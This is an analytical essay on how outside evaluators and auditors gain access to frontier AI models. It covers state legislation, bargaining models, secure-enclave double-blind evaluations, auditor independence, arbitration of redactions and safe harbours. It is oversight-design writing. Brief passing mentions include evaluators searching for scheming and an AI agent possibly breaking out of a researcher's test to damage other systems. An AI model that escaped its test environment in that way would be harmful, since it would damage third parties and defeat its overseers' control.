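In California and New York, a developer can still refuse every evaluator, as long as it is honest about this. Like the right to report refusals, a duty to describe outside assessments makes silence more informative. It doesn't help an evaluator get better terms from a developer that is willing to look bad.

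SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers some protection in lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide would probably have stayed away. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest. It would have helped developers and the public identify credible auditors, but it was not designed to give those auditors access to frontier models.

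The proposed federal Frontier Act would let the government suspend dangerous models. With that power, the government might not need a separate audit right, because a developer threatened with suspension would have a strong reason to offer access. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

#### What the auditor and the developer still have to settle

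Even in Illinois, the developer and the auditor will have to agree on the price, the length of the audit, which materials are reasonably necessary, whether the auditor can question employees, and how much of the report the developer may redact. The developer will usually have the advantage, because it can choose among auditors for a job that only it can offer. That could change if few firms qualify. The law requires auditors to have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and a developer that needs an audit every year can't wait indefinitely for a more accommodating firm.

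The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few settled standards exist for these audits, so auditors in 2028 may cite the access that evaluators obtained in 2026 and 2027, such as METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems, when auditing other companies. Developers therefore have reason to be careful about what access they grant voluntarily now, and evaluators have reason to publish the terms they receive.

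### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A legal duty can also change how much companies invest in safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari add a regulator to their game between a generalist and a specialist. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for either company or both. The companies then agree on the generalist's share of revenue, δ. The generalist brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

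In the simplest version, customers pay β₁ for the product, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. The generalist's profit is δβ₁ − β₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². The table shows what happens if they split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's level, β₀ | Final level, β₁ | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
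| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, the generalist invests because a safer product is more valuable. If a rule makes the specialist responsible for reaching a safety level of 0.4, even without the generalist's help, the generalist can spend nothing and still collect half the revenue. The product then ends up less safe than it would be without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, while a lower one changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum for the specialist makes the product less safe whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

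The last row is more encouraging, since both companies earn more under a strict rule than under none. They could not reach the same levels by promising to, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would stop at 0.75, raising its own profit to 0.31 and cutting the generalist's to 0.13. The generalist would foresee this and invest less. A rule that binds both companies removes the temptation, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

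The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that everyone can measure it, and that no company breaks the rule. It also leaves out harm to the public. The measurement assumption is particularly important for audits because, if the specialist could fake compliance, the generalist would again have reason to doubt that its investment would pay off. An independent audit could therefore help make the rule credible. The backfiring result is also a warning against auditing only the hospitals and banks that use an AI model. Illinois avoids that mistake because its audits cover the developer.

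### When a developer would rather pay the penalty

A second model helps to explain how large a penalty must be to change a developer's behaviour. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study rules that favour open models, such as the AI Act's exemptions for open-source ones. The regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, between 0 and 1, and a penalty, *p*, for falling short of it. The generalist and specialist first bargain over how to share revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve but earns the generalist less licence revenue.

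The generalist keeps its model fully closed if *p* is less than

θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − *c*)α₁],

where α₀ is the model's original performance, α₁ its performance after the specialist's work, δ the generalist's share of revenue, ε its reputational gain from openness, and *c* the cost of running the model. The terms in the brackets are the cost of releasing the model and the lost revenue, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting. For example, let the threshold be 0.5, α₀ be 1, α₁ be 1.2, δ be 0.5, ε be 0.15 and *c* be 0.01. The generalist will then stay closed unless the penalty is at least 0.70. A penalty of 0.6 would take money from it without making the model any more open.

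A sufficient penalty can benefit both companies if the model's original performance is low, because the specialist's improvements are worth more than the revenue the generalist gives up. If the original performance is high, the specialist gains at the generalist's expense. If the threshold and penalty are both too high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

Frontier AI models perform well by definition, so the formal model suggests that their developers would resist openness unless the penalty was heavy. But the formal model reduces openness to a single number, and leaves out competition between developers and the dangers of releasing a powerful AI model. A developer also loses much less by giving an auditor confidential access than by opening its model to everyone, because rivals don't get the model and customers still have to pay for it. A penalty too small to make a developer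 open its model might therefore be enough to make it accept an audit.

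## Designs that make agreement easier

Penalties discourage developers from refusing access. Better-designed agreements can make granting access less burdensome, or settle in advance the points on which talks tend to fail. Developers and evaluators have already tried some of these designs, while others come from different industries or are only proposals.

### Lowering the cost of saying yes

An evaluator can't tell which developers would lose most by granting access, so a single offer will attract all of them only if it makes up for the largest loss that any of them might face. Safeguards that reduce this largest loss therefore help more than safeguards that further reduce the losses of developers that would have agreed anyway.

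The public agency from the first example values an evaluation at 10 and makes one final offer, in money or concessions. The developer's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum. The table shows how the outcome changes as safeguards reduce that maximum.

| Highest possible cost | Agency's best offer | Developers that accept | Agency's average gain | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
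| 10 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 5 | 63% | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 6 | 8 |

Reducing the maximum cost from 10 to 5 doesn't change the offer, but every developer now accepts it. With costs spread this way, every developer accepts the agency's best offer if the evaluation is worth at least twice the highest cost. But safeguards can make an evaluation less informative. If safeguards that reduced the maximum cost to 4 also reduced the evaluation's value to 7, the agency would offer only 3.5, and one developer in eight would refuse.

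The simplest safeguard is supervision. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use escorts, staff screening and special rooms for reading documents. A developer can also log every file evaluators open and give them accounts that expire automatically and show only what the task requires. Reading rooms are better suited to reviewing documents than to running long experiments, and they need staff.

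A restricted interface lets an evaluator run certain operations on a model without holding its weights. It might return one layer's activations, which were nearly as useful as full access in the lie-detection experiments. But the developer has to guess which operations evaluators will need. An evaluator that finds something unexpected may have to ask for a new function and wait while the developer builds it.

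### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

Rooms and interfaces protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's, because the developer can see the test questions and could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to protect privacy, particularly that of evaluators.

A secure enclave is a computer whose chips encrypt the data they are working on, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Each chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using secret numbers the manufacturer built into it. Before sending any data, each side can check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.

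In August 2026 Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, using questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. They covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure in seven steps:

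1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One side rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and questions to practise on.
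5. Both upload their real material, and may hide parts of their code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes PySyft, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

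The pilot did not fully meet its own standard. Google could not remove all its proprietary code from the system without a major engineering effort, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire, but Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than a double-blind design should require.

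Larger models will be harder to evaluate this way. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. The chips would have to exchange encrypted data, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the timing of these messages might reveal something about the model's design. They also describe an earlier trial, in 2024, in which Anthropic and the British institute used a small public model and five rows of public data. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and the computers needed only 71 seconds of that.

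Secrecy on both sides has drawbacks too. If AVERI had reported an alarming failure rate, Google could not have checked the answers for marking errors. A developer that can't read the questions also can't tell whether a dishonest evaluator is using a helpful-only model to plan an attack. An enclave also doesn't reduce the damage from a delayed release or an embarrassing result.

### Standard terms

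Both enclave trials suggest that the slow part is getting people to agree. If the two sides start from a standard contract, they only need to negotiate the exceptions.

AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Staff of Transluce, AVERI, RAND, SecureBio and METR spoke at the Forum's launch, so the standard mainly reflects what evaluators want. One condition, which Charnock and colleagues quote, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". A developer and an evaluator could both accept this condition and still disagree about whether the evaluator needs output probabilities.

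Shared access levels are more precise. A contract could specify AL2, for example, and list any departures from it. Hurel and colleagues offer something similar for security. They rate the severity of seven risks for each of six kinds of access, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide each safeguard. The parties could then look up the safeguards for the access they have chosen, instead of inventing them for each contract.

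A testing programme with the same rules for everyone leaves even less to negotiate. NIST launched one in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Developers submit a model, NIST tests it on unseen data, and the results are public. This helps compare models on fixed tasks, but searching for hidden dangers usually requires tests designed for the particular model.

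A standard can also reduce access. Suppose three developers give evaluators 5, 10 and 30 days of access. A standard of at least 10 days would double the first developer's offer. But if the third then cut its offer to 10 days because that now counted as good practice, the average would drop from 15 days to 10.

A standard is more likely to become a ceiling if it needs the consent of the most reluctant developer. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which commits them to very little. A standard could avoid this problem if it set a recommended level above the minimum, and if evaluators published the terms they received.

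### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Standard terms don't help much if the developer can pick a lenient evaluator. The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, and the researchers changed several things for the rest:

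- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment.

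AI auditing has much the same conflict of interest. Illinois, for instance, will let developers choose and pay their auditors, as factories did in Gujarat. But checking an auditor's accuracy is harder in AI, because two honest teams may reach different verdicts on the same model, whereas a technician can check a chimney reading with a second probe. A second team could still rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the model, or reread some of the transcripts. This would catch invented or careless results, but not an auditor that chose easy tests.

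Randomly assigning evaluators would be the hardest part to copy, because few are qualified and they specialise. A draw might send biosecurity experts to look for scheming. A regulator could draw from a shortlist for each type of risk, but the choice would not be random if the shortlist had only one evaluator. Developers would also have to admit evaluators they had no reason to trust yet, which would raise the upper limit on what access could cost them. Central payment and accuracy checks need fewer evaluators than random assignment, so they could come first.

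Someone would have to pay for the central fund. Donors support METR, and the funder Coefficient Giving has made a multi-year commitment to OpenMined's work on enclaves, but donors can lose interest and may have strong views about AI themselves. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes Germany's TÜV organisations as its guide. These are independent inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers. The money could also come from a compulsory levy on developers. If the levy were 0.1% of revenue, a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion would pay $65 million a year, a little less than METR's donors committed in six months. A levy breaks the link between a developer's payment and its evaluator's income only if developers don't control the fund. If a government controls it, evaluators may worry about displeasing the government instead.

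An outside subsidy, like the 1/6 in the bargaining example, could also compensate developers. In the earlier calculation, a week of testing left the developer 42 million dollars worse off but was worth 80 million to everyone else, so the public would still gain after covering the developer's loss. But developers would have reason to exaggerate their losses, and few politicians would want to defend such payments to some of the world's richest companies.

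### Neutral decisions on redactions

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator may be unable to publish its main evidence. None of the published agreements of 2026 appears to let an outsider make the final decision on redactions. This would be most useful when the redacted passages support the main conclusions, as in METR's November review of Anthropic.

A neutral arbitrator could read the disputed passage in private and decide. American judges do something similar when a government agency claims a document is too sensitive to release under freedom of information law. The arbitrator would need technical knowledge and no ties to the evaluator, the developer or its rivals. Few people qualify, and the developer would have to trust one more person with its secrets.

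If arbitrators tend to split the difference, both sides have reason to exaggerate. A developer that wants to remove 10 passages will ask to remove 20. Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for salary disputes, is meant to prevent this. Each side submits one proposal, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two without changing it.

For a redaction, each side could propose replacement wording. Suppose the original text was "the model took 3.2 times as much computing power to train as the previous one". The evaluator proposes "about three times as much". If the developer proposes only "more", it will probably lose, so it has reason to offer something like "between two and five times as much". The evaluator might accept that without a ruling.

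But the method brings the proposals together only if both sides can predict the arbitrator's view. Let 0 stand for full redaction and 1 for full publication, and suppose the arbitrator picks the proposal closer to their own view. The gap between the two sides' best proposals is then

1/*f*,

where *f* is the probability density of the arbitrator's view at its median. If that view is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, *f* is 1, and the best proposals are the two extremes. If both sides know that it is between 0.4 and 0.6, *f* is 5, and they propose 0.4 and 0.6. Arbitrators could make themselves more predictable by publishing their reasons, leaving out the secrets.

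The arbitrator should also be able to reject both proposals if either would be dangerous, because an arbitrator can later release a passage that was wrongly withheld, but can't take back one that reveals how to make a weapon. A short deadline would stop a developer from delaying an unwelcome report by disputing every line.

### Access that widens after a trigger

A developer may refuse deep access to every model but accept it for the few that turn out to be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper access for larger jumps in capability, and the Frontier Model Forum links outside assessment to how close a model is to a capability threshold. A contract could give the evaluator modest access at first and a right to more if a stated event occurs. No published contract with a frontier developer appears to contain such a right. Anthropic's tiers widen access as an evaluator earns trust,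 regardless of the model's capabilities.

Suppose white-box access costs the developer 20 and is worth 100 to the evaluator if the model is dangerous, but only 5 if it isn't. If both sides put the chance of danger at 10%, immediate access is worth 14.5 to the evaluator on average, which is less than it costs the developer. A promise to grant access only if a test shows the model is dangerous costs the developer 2 on average and is worth 10 to the evaluator. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 2% expects the promise to cost only 0.4.

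A developer that knows its model will meet the condition expects to lose the full 20 and will probably refuse to sign. That is adverse selection again, but an evaluator that can report the refusal can at least warn the public.

The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft showed why the trigger should be something that outsiders can verify and neither side controls. A successful attack on a simulated company network, in a test run by a government institute, would be a better trigger than a developer's own opinion that its model is "much more capable". A developer might still train a model to fall just short of the threshold, and a test that is hard today may be trivial in a year, so the parties would need to revise their triggers regularly.

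A contract could also grant access after an incident. One signed before the Hugging Face breach could have set the length of the researchers' visit and the records OpenAI had to keep, when neither side yet knew whom the findings would embarrass.

A clause that grants more access after an incident gives developers a reason to hide incidents, but the contract can counter this by granting even more access if a concealed incident is discovered. If the extra access lowers the developer's payoff by 3 when it reports an incident and by 20 when someone else discovers it, the developer does better by reporting whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is above 15%.

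### Safe harbours for researchers

Researchers who test a released model don't need an agreement if they can be sure the developer won't punish them. A safe harbour is a promise, in a company policy or a law, not to sue people or close their accounts for testing a model in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection of this kind, and that developers' policies often discouraged such research.

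Software security offers a precedent. Many companies publish rules for reporting flaws, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. Similar rules for AI might require researchers to report dangerous flaws privately first, avoid harming other users, and collect no more data than they need. Experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop called for legal protections and standard evaluation practices, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

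A safe harbour also strengthens the bargaining position of evaluators that do negotiate, because it improves what they can do without an agreement. Suppose testing the released model is worth 4 to an evaluator, but there is a 50% chance that the developer will close its account before it learns anything. Its fallback is then worth 2, so it would accept a pre-release agreement worth 3. With a safe harbour, the fallback is worth 4, and the developer has to offer an agreement worth at least that much. Some deals may fail as a result, but the evaluator can still test the released model.

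Safe harbours don't help researchers who need unreleased models, helpful-only versions or internals. Somebody also has to decide who acted in good faith. If the developer decides, its promise gives critics little protection. A university or independent panel could vet researchers in advance, though this would create a new gatekeeper. A developer's promise also doesn't bind anyone else. If an AI agent breaks out of a researcher's test and damages another company's systems, that company can still sue the researcher.
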